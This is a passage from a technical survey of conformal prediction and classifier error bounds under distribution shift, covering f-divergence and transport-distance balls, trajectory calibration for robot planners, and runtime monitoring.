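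The threshold is the weighted quantile of Tibshirani and colleagues, taken at the corrected level β instead of 1 − α. The proof combines the two earlier arguments:

1. Fix the calibration data and an input x. By the two-outcome reduction, coverage at x under the target labels is at least g of the coverage at x under the source labels.
2. Average over target inputs. Because g is convex, the average of g is at least g of the average.
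3. That average is the coverage under a pure covariate shift, which the weighted quantile guarantees to be at least β. Coverage under Q is therefore at least g(β) = 1 − α.

For total variation, this requires α to be at least ρ. Ai and Ren give the condition as α ≥ ρ/2, which fits a definition of total variation without the factor of ½. The method reduces to ordinary weighted conformal prediction when ρ is 0, and to the method of Cauchois and colleagues when there is no covariate shift.

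When the operator estimates the ratio, coverage falls by at most the Lei–Candès bound (half the mean absolute error of the ratio) times the slope of g at β. That slope is about 1.25 for a KL radius of 0.01 and α = 10%. Ai and Ren also give a doubly robust version.

The same reasoning applies to the screening classifier's error rate. Reweighting gives an estimate of 2.5%, and adding a KL ball of radius 0.01 for the conditional shift gives an upper bound of 5.0%. A single ball for the whole shift needs a radius of 0.32, the sum of the two parts, and gives a bound of 16.5%.

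The separate treatment loses this advantage when the conditional shift affects only some inputs, because the radius must hold for the worst of them. If the error rate on indirect messages rises from 5.5% to 50%, the KL divergence within that group is 0.79. Using this radius at every input gives a limit of 39%, against a true error of 20.3%. A single joint ball gives a lower limit, 26%, because it averages the conditional divergence over the target population. An operator can get both advantages by reweighting first and then limiting the average conditional divergence over target inputs, which is 0.31 here. The two-outcome reduction applies unchanged to the reweighted population and gives a limit of 22%. But an operator would need target labels, or a good reason, to assume any of these radii.

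### Results for the weighted method

Ai and Ren first tested the method on simulated data with 50 features, 2,000 source examples and 2,000 target examples, with half of each set reserved for calibration or testing. They created the covariate shift by changing the means of two features. They created the conditional shift by making large deviations from the true regression line 1.59 times as likely, raising their share from 6.3% to 10%. This is the worst conditional shift for 90% coverage within a KL radius of 0.01, so the simulation tests the guarantee at its limit.

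Ordinary and weighted conformal prediction both covered less than 90%. Weighted robust conformal prediction came very close to 90% when the radius was 0.01 and exceeded it modestly at larger radii. The joint ball covered far more than 90% and often gave infinite intervals. At the largest covariate shift, the joint KL radius is 0.65, which puts the corrected level so close to 100% that a finite interval requires about 17,000 calibration examples, but Ai and Ren had 1,000.

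Three more tests were based on real data, with a target coverage of 80%. The first predicted whether people in South Dakota earned more than $50,000 a year, using source data from New York. The second predicted how willing participants in a replication study were to share headlines about COVID, using data from the original study. The third used data on 10,391 students, with simulated outcomes and two features hidden to create a conditional shift. In all three, ordinary and weighted conformal prediction covered less than 80%, and the joint ball covered much more. The combined method stayed near 80% over a wide range of radii, with smaller prediction sets than the joint ball.

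In the New York and South Dakota test, weighted conformal prediction came closer to the target than the unweighted method but still missed it, because the relationship between personal characteristics and income differs between the two states. In this test and the COVID test, Ai and Ren tried KL radii from 0.005 to 0.04, which allow for coverage to fall by roughly 4 to 12 percentage points from 80%. A suitable radius lay in that range, but the operator would have had to choose it without seeing the South Dakota incomes.

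### Total variation when a population drifts

Without correction, the marginal coverage of ordinary conformal prediction falls by at most the total variation distance. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) adds a calibration-conditional version of this bound, which lowers the guaranteed coverage by a further √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), or 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 calibration examples and δ = 5%.

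These results assume one source population and one target population. Often the population drifts instead, and recent calibration examples resemble the new input more than old ones do. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give each calibration example a weight v_i between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and use the weighted quantile as the threshold. They show that coverage falls short of 1 − α by at most

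Σ v_i · d_i / (1 + Σ v_i),

where d_i is the total variation distance between the full sequence of examples and the same sequence with example i and the new example exchanged. If the data are exchangeable, every d_i is 0 and nothing is lost. For independent examples, d_i is at most twice the total variation distance between the distribution of example i and that of the new one.

Suppose the share of indirect messages rises steadily from 10% to 40% while the operator collects 1,000 calibration messages, and nothing else changes. The distance from exchanging two messages then equals the difference in that share between their dates. With equal weights, the bound is 15 percentage points. If each message has 99% of the weight of the next, the bound falls to 3 points, but the effective sample size falls to about 200. The operator never estimates a density ratio, and the bound would also hold if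 the labeling rules drifted, though with larger distances.

These weights reduce the influence of older data. They depend on when an example arrived, whereas the weights in weighted conformal prediction depend on its content and correct for a known difference. After a single jump from P to Q, all calibration examples are equally out of date, so no choice of weights helps much. In the screening example, the bound would again be about 30 points.

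Barber and colleagues prove a tighter version in which the distances compare only the nonconformity scores before and after the exchange. Drift in features the classifier ignores may change the inputs greatly but barely change the scores. On records of electricity use in Australia, ordinary conformal prediction's coverage fell far below its 90% target for a long period, while their weighted method stayed close to 90%. To compute the bound, the operator must know how fast the population is drifting, just as a bound over a ball requires knowing the ball's radius.

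## Perturbed digits and photographs: bounds over Wasserstein and Lévy–Prokhorov balls

An f-divergence ignores how similar inputs are. Suppose dust on a camera lens leaves a faint grey dot on every target photograph but on no source photograph. Then no image has positive probability under both P and Q. The density ratio does not exist, the KL and chi-squared divergences are infinite, and total variation has its maximum value of 1. Any bound that uses these divergences between the two distributions of photographs is vacuous, even though the classifier may label almost every photograph as it would without the dot.

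Transport distances measure how far probability mass has to move to turn P into Q, so a shift that moves every input slightly counts as small.

### The cost of moving probability

A transport plan pairs source examples with target examples so that the first members of the pairs follow P and the second members follow Q. The Wasserstein distance is the lowest average distance between partners that any plan can achieve:

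W(P, Q) = inf E‖Z − Z′‖.

The infimum is over all plans, and Z and Z′ are the two members of a pair. For the dusty lens, one plan pairs each photograph with a copy that has the dot, so W is at most the size of the change the dot makes. A stricter version, W_∞, uses the largest distance between paired members instead of the average. For single numbers, such as nonconformity scores, W is the area between the two cumulative distribution functions.

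Many shifts combine small changes to most inputs with large changes to a few. If 5% of target messages also used a new cipher, a W_∞ ball would need a radius large enough to cover the change from an ordinary message to an enciphered one, and it would then allow every message to change that much. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) describes such shifts with two numbers, ε and ρ. The Lévy–Prokhorov ball contains every Q for which some transport plan moves at most a fraction ρ of the probability farther than ε.

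They prove that any such Q can be produced by moving every example by up to ε and then moving a fraction ρ of the examples anywhere. The size and direction of each move may depend on the example, so the ball includes shifts concentrated on the inputs where the classifier is weakest. Setting ε to 0 gives the total variation ball, and setting ρ to 0 gives the W_∞ ball. Each example is a pair of an input and a label, so the ball also covers conditional shifts. Changing a label normally counts as a long move and therefore counts toward ρ.

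### From a ball of images to a threshold

The operator needs a threshold for scores, but knows about changes to images. The link is a Lipschitz constant k, the most that the score can change when the example moves by one unit of distance. The worst-case threshold then follows in four steps:

1. Take a plan that moves at most a fraction ρ of the examples farther than ε. In all the other pairs, the two scores differ by at most kε. The score distributions therefore lie within a Lévy–Prokhorov ball with radii kε and ρ.
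2. Fix a threshold t. If a target score is above t, then either its source partner's score is above t − kε, or the two scores differ by more than kε. The second case has probability at most ρ, so target miscoverage is at most P(S > t − kε) + ρ.
3. Set t to the 1 − α + ρ quantile of the source scores, plus kε. The first term is then at most α − ρ, and target miscoverage is at most α.
4. No lower threshold works for the whole ball of scores. The worst distribution raises every score by kε and then moves a fraction ρ from just below the threshold to just above it.

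The radius ρ thus raises the quantile level, and the radius ε raises the threshold directly. As with total variation, the threshold is finite only if ρ is smaller than α.

In the text-screening example, the score is one minus the classifier's probability for a label, and the ordinary threshold at α = 10% was 0.8. Suppose that 95% of source scores are at or below 0.9, and that the operator allows for ρ = 5% and kε = 0.02. The new threshold is 0.9 + 0.02 = 0.92, so the prediction set includes every label with a probability of at least 8%, whereas the ordinary threshold required at least 20%. If kε were 0.1, the threshold would be 1 and every set would contain both labels.

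As with the f-divergence balls, a slightly higher quantile level makes up for the finite calibration set. With 1,000 calibration examples and the same α and ρ, the level rises from 95% to about 95.2%.

### Noisy digits and photographs

The first tests used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and ImageNet, whose photographs fall into 1,000 classes. Aolaritei and colleagues calibrated on clean images with a target coverage of 90%. They added random noise between −u and u to every pixel of the test images and replaced a fraction p of the test labels with neighbouring ones. The three settings were p = 1% with u = 0.25, p = 2.5% with u = 0.5, and p = 5% with u = 1. They repeated each test on 30 random splits of the data.

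The two kinds of damage correspond to the two radii. The experiments used ρ = p and allowed the scores to rise by 2u, which amounts to assuming k = 2 when distance is the largest change to any pixel. The score was the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives a label. At the largest noise level, the threshold therefore rises by 2, which admits labels with about a seventh of the probability otherwise required.

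Ordinary conformal prediction lost more coverage as the noise and label errors increased. The Lévy–Prokhorov method and the chi-squared method of Cauchois and colleagues both kept coverage at or above 90% in every setting. The two methods produced prediction sets of similar size on ImageNet, but the Lévy–Prokhorov sets were much smaller on MNIST.

The chi-squared method can work here even though the images themselves have no density ratio, because its proof requires only a limit on the divergence between the score distributions. But nothing about the noise indicates what that limit should be. Aolaritei and colleagues used k = 2 throughout for their own method, but tuned the chi-squared radius separately for each setting until coverage was high enough. They found coverage so sensitive to the radius that it was hard to avoid overshooting, so some of the difference in set size on MNIST may come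 from the tuning.

That value is also unproven. Estimating a true Lipschitz constant from the data gave a loose bound, since a score can change much faster in some unusual region than it does near real images. They chose 2 because it was enough in these tests. An operator with no labeled target data could not have checked this, and the theorem guarantees coverage only if k limits how fast the score changes.

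The third test used iWildCam, the wildlife photographs described earlier. The calibration images came from cameras that had also supplied training data, and the test images came from new cameras. Nobody knows how a change of camera divides into small and large moves, so Aolaritei and colleagues tried a grid of values, with threshold increases of up to 2 and ρ of up to 2%. Many combinations gave 90% coverage, and the best of them included about 7 of the 182 possible labels per photograph. Finding those combinations required the target labels, and Aolaritei and colleagues leave estimating ε and ρ to future work.

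### Why a fixed classifier's error depends on its margins

To bound a fixed classifier's error rate, the operator needs to know both how far inputs can move and how many examples lie near the decision boundary. The scores above change gradually with the input, but a prediction changes abruptly at the boundary, so an arbitrarily small move can turn a correct answer into a mistake.

The margin of an example is the classifier's raw score for the true label minus its highest raw score for any other label. A positive margin means the classifier's answer is correct, and a small positive margin means a small change could make it wrong.

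Suppose two classifiers each misclassify 1% of source examples. Classifier A correctly classifies the other 99% with a margin of 1. Classifier B correctly classifies 89% with a margin of 1 and 10% with a margin of 0.1. For both, moving an input by one unit changes the margin by at most 1, and a margin of 0 counts as a mistake. The table gives the highest error rate consistent with these facts.

| Ambiguity set | Classifier A | Classifier B |
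|---|---|---|
| No shift | 1% | 1% |
| Wasserstein ball of radius 0.005 | 1.5% | 6% |
| Lévy–Prokhorov ball with ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5% | 1.5% | 11.5% |

In the Wasserstein ball, examples move by at most 0.005 on average. Reversing an answer with a margin of 1 takes a move of 1, so at most 0.5% of classifier A's answers can change. A move of 0.1 is enough to reverse classifier B's answers near the boundary, so the same average move can change 5% of all its answers. In the Lévy–Prokhorov ball, every example can move by 0.1, so all of B's answers near the boundary can change.

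Both limits have general formulas. For the Lévy–Prokhorov ball, the argument in step 2 gives

Q(error) ≤ P(margin ≤ kε) + ρ,

where k is now the Lipschitz constant of the margin. For the Wasserstein ball, the operator replaces the error count with a ramp loss. This loss is 1 for margins of 0 or less, falls in a straight line to 0 at a margin of c, and stays at 0 above that. It is never smaller than the error count, and its slope is at most 1/c, so moving the inputs by an average distance W can raise its average by at most kW/c. Therefore

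Q(error) ≤ (average ramp loss under P) + kW/c.

For classifier B, c = 0.1 gives a limit of 1% + 5% = 6%, the figure in the table. With c = 1, each example near the boundary already has a ramp loss of 0.9, and the limit rises to 10.5%. The operator can measure the margins on labeled source data. The Wasserstein formula assumes that labels stay the same as the inputs move, so the limit must also include the fraction of any labels that change. An opponent who chooses the perturbations can target the examples near the boundary, but these limits still hold if every change stays within the ball.

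### Bounding the coverage gap by the distance between scores

An operator who can compare source and target scores directly does not need a Lipschitz constant. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, use this approach for regression. If the calibration set is large, the difference between actual and intended coverage is at most

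√(2LW),

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the source and target scores, and L is the highest density of the source scores.

The square root comes from the area of a triangle. Suppose the target's cumulative distribution function is higher than the source's by g at the threshold. To the right of the threshold, the target's function cannot fall and the source's can rise at a rate of at most L, so the gap takes a distance of at least g/L to close. The area between the curves, which equals W, is therefore at least g²/(2L), so g is at most √(2LW). If the source's function is higher, the same argument works to the left.

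Xu and colleagues use an example to explain why they prefer the Wasserstein distance to total variation. The source scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One shift moves the top 5% of scores to between 0.90 and 0.95, and another moves the top 4% to between 0 and 0.04. Total variation is 0.05 for the first shift and 0.04 for the second, while the Wasserstein distances are 0.0025 and 0.0384. Averaged over all possible target levels, coverage changes by 0.25 percentage points under the first shift and 3.84 under the second, so only the Wasserstein distance ranks the shifts by their effect on coverage.

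At a single level, however, total variation gives the better bound in this example. The largest changes in coverage are 5 and 4 points, equal to the total variation distances, whereas the bound √(2LW) is 7 and 28 points. The Wasserstein distance is more useful here as a quantity to reduce in training than as a certificate.

Xu and colleagues split the distance between the source and target scores into two parts by imagining target inputs whose labels follow the source pattern. The distance from the source scores to these imagined scores comes from the covariate shift, and the remaining distance to the real target scores comes from the conditional shift. Weighting the calibration scores by the density ratio removes the first part but again requires P and Q to overlap. To reduce the second part, they train the regression to minimize its prediction error plus β times a sum of Wasserstein distances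 between score distributions.

Target scores depend on target labels, so the operator can't estimate this distance from unlabeled inputs. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the target population is an unknown mixture of several labeled training populations, such as different road segments. Training then makes each population's scores resemble the weighted calibration scores. The method offers no protection against patterns in the target that are absent from every training population.

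They tested the method on six datasets: the airfoil data with added shifts, three sets of traffic speeds and two records of epidemics. Over target levels from 10% to 90%, coverage differed from the target by 3.2 percentage points on average. The intervals were on average 37% smaller than those of a worst-case method that covers every possible mixture. But coverage sometimes fell below the target, which the worst-case method is designed to prevent. The new method's intervals were also longer than those of ordinary and weighted conformal prediction, because making the scores alike increases the regression's errors.

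On the Seattle traffic data, weighting alone made coverage worse because it removed only the covariate shift, which had partly cancelled the effect of the conditional shift on the scores.

### Learning weights from the scores of all possible labels

Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, criticize the square-root bound because it is the same at every target level and therefore loose at most of them. They instead show that the coverage gap, averaged over all levels, is at most L · W. Computing W still requires labeled target examples.

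Their second bound needs only unlabeled target inputs. A classifier scores every possible label, so the true label's score must lie between the lowest and highest scores. The lowest scores over all target inputs form one distribution, and the highest form another. The unknown cumulative distribution function of the true labels' scores lies between the cumulative distribution functions of these two. At each score, the operator can therefore calculate an upper limit on the distance between the unknown function and the source function, and then average these limits over the source scores.

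The range can be very wide. If the screening classifier gives a message probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the true label's score is 0.05 if the classifier is right and 0.95 if it is wrong. For a confident classifier, the range therefore runs from the scores of a population on which it is always right to those of one on which it is always wrong. The bound is valid but gives little information about coverage at any particular level.

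Correia and Louizos train weights for the calibration examples to make the bound as small as possible, then run conformal prediction with those weights. In a second version, they replace the lowest scores with the scores of labels drawn from the classifier's probabilities, and the highest scores with the scores of labels drawn uniformly at random. The true scores usually lie between these two distributions, but no theorem guarantees this.

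They tested both versions on iWildCam and on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, to ImageNet photographs at five severity levels. They used 300 labeled source images and 300 unlabeled target images, and aimed for 90% coverage. Each cell of the table shows average coverage, with the average number of labels per set in brackets.

| Calibration | iWildCam | ImageNet-C, severity 1 | ImageNet-C, severity 3 | ImageNet-C, severity 5 |
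|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 79.6% (24) | 78.7% (2.7) | 58.7% (3.3) | 29.8% (3.3) |
| Estimated density ratio | 80.3% (26) | 84.0% (5.3) | 71.7% (13) | 48.2% (29) |
| Transport weights, lowest and highest scores | 85.2% (38) | 92.7% (18) | 89.4% (72) | 74.7% (151) |
| Transport weights, model and random labels | 88.2% (46) | 94.8% (29) | 93.5% (123) | 84.0% (266) |
| Optimal | 90.0% (52) | 89.8% (11) | 89.9% (80) | 89.7% (339) |

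Under severe corruption, the transport weights came much closer to 90% coverage than estimated density ratios did, and their coverage barely changed when Correia and Louizos added a label shift. A competing method, which adjusts the threshold according to the classifier's uncertainty on target inputs, had 86% coverage at severity 5 without the label shift but only 31% with it.

The weights can also overcorrect. At severity 1, the second version covered 94.8% and returned nearly three times as many labels as necessary. Correia and Louizos advise operators to check for a shift before using the method, because unweighted calibration may work better when there is little or no shift. At severity 5, even optimal calibration needs 339 of the 1,000 labels.

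### Calibrating on the classifier's own predictions

Another way to manage without target labels is to treat the classifier's predictions on target inputs as if they were true labels. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, bound the coverage that this pseudo-calibration loses. They use the negative margin as the nonconformity score, and assume that the class proportions stay the same and that the inputs within each class move by a limited distance. Coverage is then at least

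1 − α − (average ramp loss under P) − kW,

where the ramp has c = 1, k is the Lipschitz constant of the margin, and W is the average over classes of the Wasserstein distance within each class.

The proof adds the margin argument to standard conformal prediction. The predicted label of a new target input scores above the threshold with probability at most α, because the operator calibrated on predicted labels from the same population. If the prediction is correct, the true label has the same score. The prediction set therefore misses the true label only if the predicted label scores above the threshold or the classifier is wrong, and the ramp-loss formula bounds the probability that the classifier is wrong. At α = 10% and kW = 0.005, the guaranteed coverage is 88.5% for classifier A and 79.5% for classifier B.

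The operator can measure the ramp loss on source data but cannot estimate W from unlabeled inputs, because W depends on how each class has moved. If two equally common classes swapped places, the overall input distribution would not change, even though both classes had moved a long way. Siahkali and colleagues treat the distance as a specification known in advance, such as a limit on a sensor's drift. In their plots of the bound, they instead computed the ramp loss on the target data using the true labels, which an operator would not have.

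Even the distance between the input distributions as a whole is hard to estimate for images. When the inputs vary in d > 2 independent directions, the error of an estimate from n samples shrinks roughly like n^(−1/d). With d = 10, halving that error takes about 1,000 times as many samples.

Pseudo-calibration tends to set the threshold too low, because the predicted label always has the lowest score. Siahkali and colleagues therefore replace the predicted label with a random one when the classifier's uncertainty passes a cutoff. They choose the cutoff so that coverage on labeled source data reaches 1 − α. They prove that the replacement never lowers coverage on the target data compared with using predicted labels alone, but they don't prove that coverage reaches 1 − α after a shift.

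Their tests changed the appearance of images and added noise, with a coverage target of 80%. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The table gives the results for the largest shift on each dataset, with the average number of labels per set in brackets.

| Labels used for calibration | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True source labels | 27.6% (0.5) | 32.9% (0.9) | 59.6% (2.9) |
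| Predicted target labels | 34.7% (0.8) | 29.9% (0.8) | 38.1% (0.8) |
| Predicted and random target labels | 43.7% (1.2) | 77.7% (4.8) | 90.1% (39) |
| True target labels | 81.3% (5.5) | 80.8% (5.0) | 79.7% (9.8) |

On both CIFAR datasets, using predicted target labels gave lower coverage than using the original source labels. Adding random labels nearly reached the target coverage on CIFAR-10, fell far short of it on MNIST, and exceeded it on CIFAR-100, with prediction sets four times as large as necessary. Without target labels, the operator would not know which outcome had occurred.

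## A robot planner in a changed environment: error bounds over whole trajectories

The bounds so far apply to one new example at a time. A self-driving car uses a learned predictor many times in a drive, and one bad prediction may cause a collision. Its operator therefore needs to bound the probability of a serious error at any point in the drive.

*When Environments Shift* presents a method for this and tests it in a simulator. A car drives along a two-lane road with two other vehicles, one of which is coming towards it in the car's lane. At each time step, a predictor forecasts where both vehicles will be over the next several steps, and a planner finds a path that avoids them. The car follows only the first step of that path, then the process repeats. The aim is to keep a safe distance from both vehicles throughout the drive with probability at least 90%.

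### A union bound or one score per trajectory

One approach is to use a union bound, which adds up the bounds on the error probability at each step. If the total over 50 steps must be at most 10%, each step can have an error probability of at most 0.2%. Certifying that with conformal prediction takes at least 499 calibration trajectories.

A union bound is also loose when errors cluster. If each of a trajectory's 50 steps has a 0.2% chance of an error, the union bound is 10%. If the steps are independent, 9.5% of trajectories contain an error. If the errors at every step fall in the same trajectories, only 0.2% of trajectories contain one.

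The alternative is to give each trajectory a single nonconformity score:

score = max (distance between predicted and actual position) / σ.

The maximum covers every time step, every number of steps ahead and every vehicle. The constant σ is a typical error for that kind of prediction, estimated from separate data. Without it, the large errors of long-range forecasts would determine the threshold for short-range ones too. If the score is below the threshold, every prediction in the trajectory is within its allowed error. Each trajectory counts as one example, however many steps it has, so calibration works as it does for single examples, and 9 trajectories are enough for a finite threshold at 10%.

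The difference between a union bound and a single score is larger under a shift. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* that a union bound over H steps works only if the total variation distance is below α/H, while a single score works for any distance below α. With α = 10% and a distance of 5%, a single score needs at least 19 trajectories to give a finite threshold. A union bound over 50 steps cannot give one however many trajectories are used, because 5% exceeds the 0.2% available for each step.

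### From the threshold to the planner's constraints

Calibration normally uses recorded trajectories from the source population, but *When Environments Shift* uses data from a diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into realistic synthetic data. The researchers trained the model on several traffic conditions, which they describe by the average sideways speed of the other vehicles. The car briefly measures this speed, and the model generates data for the matching condition. Generating whole trajectories is slow, so the version they tested generates the prediction errors directly. The largest scaled error in each synthetic set is one calibration score.

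Synthetic scores (P) will not match the scores in real traffic (Q) exactly. The method therefore adds a correction based on a ball around P. The theory allows f-divergence or Lévy–Prokhorov balls, and the experiments use the special case W_∞, in which every score can move by up to r. The allowed error for each prediction is then

σ × (threshold + r).

The planner must keep a safe distance from every position within this allowed error of the predicted one. For example, suppose σ is 0.2 meters, the threshold is 1.5, r is 0.5 and the safe distance is 1 meter. The allowed error is then 0.4 meters, so the path must stay at least 1.4 meters from the predicted position. Without the correction, the minimum distance would be 1.3 meters.

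If the planner finds a path that meets the constraints at every step, the car is guaranteed to keep its safe distance at every step with probability at least 90%, averaged over calibration sets. Calibration accounts for the predictor's errors under P, but protection against the shift depends entirely on r.

### Safety and coverage with and without the correction

The researchers created ten target environments by making the other vehicles slightly faster and changing their destinations. They used five environments to train the diffusion model and held out the other five. They compared calibration on one fixed environment, calibration on synthetic data without a correction, and two corrected versions.

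When the car planned its path once at the start, calibrating on the fixed environment led to frequent safety violations, and calibrating on uncorrected synthetic data led to some. Replanning at every step reduced collisions even when coverage was poor, because the car could react before a wrong prediction became dangerous. A low collision rate is therefore weak evidence that the prediction regions are valid. Both corrected versions kept safety close to 100% and met the 90% coverage target in all ten environments.

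The two corrected versions obtain r differently. One estimates it from a few target trajectories. For conditions without such data, the researchers suggest pooling data from the most similar conditions. The other calculates r from the diffusion model's error on held-out data, but this calculation does not fully support the guarantee. It bounds the 2-Wasserstein distance, a root mean square, while the correction requires a limit on how far any score moves. If 1% of scores moved by 10r and the rest stayed in place, the root mean square would be r.

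A more conservative correction would still be valid for such a bound. At most a fraction (r/ε)² of the scores can move farther than ε, so at most 5% can move farther than 4.5r. By the Lévy–Prokhorov argument, the operator could use the 95% quantile plus 4.5r instead of the 90% quantile plus r. This still requires r to bound the distance between the scores, but the calculation bounds the distribution of each prediction error separately, which does not determine the distribution of their maximum.

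Speed is another limit. Planning takes about 42 milliseconds per step, and generating 500 to 1,000 synthetic samples brings the total to under half a second. The simulated car takes a step every 125 milliseconds, so a real car might need faster hardware or fewer samples.

### How shift accumulates over steps

An operator may find it easier to limit the shift at one step than over a whole trajectory. Suppose that a pedestrian changes direction with probability 10% at each step under P and 11% under Q, whatever happened before. The largest density ratio at each step is 0.11/0.10 = 1.1. The ratio for a whole trajectory is the product of the ratios at its steps, and this determines how each measure grows:

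- **Ratio bounds multiply.** Over 50 steps, the bound is 1.1^50, or about 117.
- **KL divergence adds.** The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the divergence of the trajectory is the sum of the average divergences at each step. This is the chain rule.
- **Chi-squared divergence multiplies after adding 1**, as it does across independent features. A limit of c at every step gives at most (1 + c)^T − 1 over T steps.
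- **Total variation adds at most.** Imagine generating a source and a target trajectory side by side. While they are identical, it is possible to keep them identical at the next step with probability at least 1 − d, where d is the distance at that step. They therefore differ after T steps with probability at most Td.

The last column of the table shows the resulting limit on the target failure rate if 1% of source trajectories fail.

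| Measure | One step | 50 steps | Limit on target failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio bound | 1.1 | 117 | vacuous |
| Total variation | 0.01 | at most 0.50 | 51% |
| KL divergence | 0.00054 nats | 0.027 nats | 4.1% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.0011 | 0.057 | 3.4% |

The ratio reaches 117 only if the pedestrian changes direction at all 50 steps, which has probability 10^−50 under P. The bound is correct, but it is set by a trajectory that will practically never occur. Adding up total variation over the steps also gives a loose bound, because the actual distance between the two trajectory distributions is only 0.09. KL and chi-squared give much lower bounds because they average over trajectories.

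The same growth affects weighted calibration. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an existing method that reweights whole trajectories by their density ratios when an agent's behavior changes. In the pedestrian example, 1,000 calibration trajectories would have an effective sample size of about 950. If the chance of changing direction instead rose from 10% to 20%, the effective sample size would be about 5.

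A shift that occurs only at the start does not accumulate. Zhao and colleagues tested a simulated robot arm that moves a box. The box started at a random position within a square, and they shifted the square by 5% of its width along each side. The two squares overlap by 90%, so the total variation distance between the distributions of starting positions is about 0.10. If the arm and box behave in the same way from any given start, the distance between the distributions of whole trajectories is still about 0.10 after 917 steps.

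### Monitoring a requirement during a run

Zhao and colleagues apply trajectory scores to runtime monitoring, which predicts during a run whether a system will meet its requirements. They state the requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on how measured quantities change over time, such as "the aircraft stays above 60 feet for the next 105 steps". The logic assigns each trajectory a robustness value, which is positive if the trajectory meets the requirement and negative if it violates it. For the altitude requirement, the value is the lowest altitude during those steps minus 60 feet.

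The nonconformity score is the predicted robustness minus the actual robustness. If the predicted robustness is 15 feet and the threshold for the score is 8 feet, the actual robustness is at least 7 feet with the chosen probability. If this lower bound is not positive, the monitor cannot certify the requirement, and the operator can intervene.

As with the perturbed images, the limit only has to hold for the score distributions. Because the score is a function of the trajectory, the distance between score distributions is never larger than the distance between trajectory distributions, and it can be much smaller. In one test, Zhao and colleagues added random noise to a simulated F-16's altitude at every step, with a standard deviation of 3 feet in the source data and 3.5 feet in the target data. Over the 106 steps, the total variation distance between trajectory distributions is about 0.7,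 far too large for a target coverage of 80%. They estimated the distance between score distributions at 0.142. Calibrating at about 94% on source data gave the intended 80% coverage on target data, while the uncorrected monitor fell short of 80%.

That estimate used 1,000 target trajectories, which an operator may not have before deployment. In a later paper on drone swarms, *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the radius is often not known exactly and treat it as a setting to adjust.

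*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) uses the logic to override a controller as well as monitor it. A learned controller sets the throttle of a simulated F-16, which has to stay close to a target airspeed for the last seconds of a one-minute flight. Every 0.1 seconds, a "shield" predicts the airspeed for different throttle settings, adds a conformal error margin, and looks for a setting that meets the requirement in the worst case. If none does, it picks the setting with the highest worst-case robustness.

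Each controller flew the aircraft 20 times in each condition. The hardest condition combined a different aerodynamic model, limited throttle, noise, delays and a sudden change of target speed. In that condition, the aircraft met the requirement in 12 flights without a shield, 15 with a simple limit on throttle changes and 19 with the conformal shield. The conformal shield's improvement over no shield is unlikely to be due to chance. But if it were no better than the simple limit, it would still lead by at least this much about 9% of the time.

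Beirami and Islam describe the result as a strong probabilistic guarantee under distribution shift, but their calibration does not support that. The margin covers the next airspeed with probability 70%, while the requirement covers 50 steps in the hardest condition, so a union bound over those steps is vacuous. They calibrated the margin on undisturbed flights without the shield, made enlarging the margin for a shift optional, and reported no radius. The 19 successful flights are evidence about this simulator, and no theorem in the paper extends that evidence to other conditions.

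### When the planner changes the states it meets

The shield can also make a fixed calibration set outdated, because its throttle changes take the aircraft into states that the original controller would have reached less often. Similarly, a larger error margin makes a car's planner choose a different path, pedestrians respond to that path, and the prediction errors change. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, calls this an endogenous distribution shift. *When Environments Shift* leaves such shifts to future work, so its radius would have to cover any such reactions.

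Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, limit the shift by limiting how much the plan changes. They start with an error margin large enough to be safe, run the plan many times, and recalibrate. Before using the new plan, they add the largest change in prediction errors that it could cause. Suppose that the current margin is 2 meters, the recalibrated one is 1 meter, and each meter of change in the margin can change the errors by at most 0.5 meters. The next margin m must then satisfy

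m ≥ 1 + 0.5 × (2 − m),

so the smallest safe value is 1.33 meters. The assumed sensitivity of 0.5 takes the place of the radius, and the guarantee depends on it in the same way.

In a simulation with one car and one pedestrian, this method kept coverage at the 90% target while the margin shrank. Recalibrating without the extra allowance reduced coverage to almost zero in the early rounds. A likely reason is that the cautious first plan kept the car far from the pedestrian, who barely reacted, so the recalibrated margin was too small once the car drove closer.

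As with any repeated recalibration, each update adds another chance of drawing an unlucky calibration set, which is 5% here. Over 20 updates, the union bound on the chance of at least one unlucky set reaches 100%.

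## Image models without target labels: what cannot be bounded

Every method so far relies on information or an assumption about the target population that its unlabeled inputs do not show, such as that labels follow the same pattern as in the source, or that Q lies within a stated radius of P. Without such an assumption, no amount of labeled source data and unlabeled target inputs can bound a classifier's target error.

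### Two worlds that produce the same data

Suppose an operator has a classifier f with two possible labels, plenty of labeled source images and plenty of unlabeled target images. Consider two worlds that differ only in the correct labels of the target images, so that f has a target error of 0% in world 1 and 100% in world 2. The operator sees the same data in both worlds and would therefore compute the same upper bound. To hold in world 2, that bound must be 100%, which makes it vacuous in world 1 too. Allowing the bound to fail with probability δ barely helps, because it must still equal 100% with probability at least 1 − δ.

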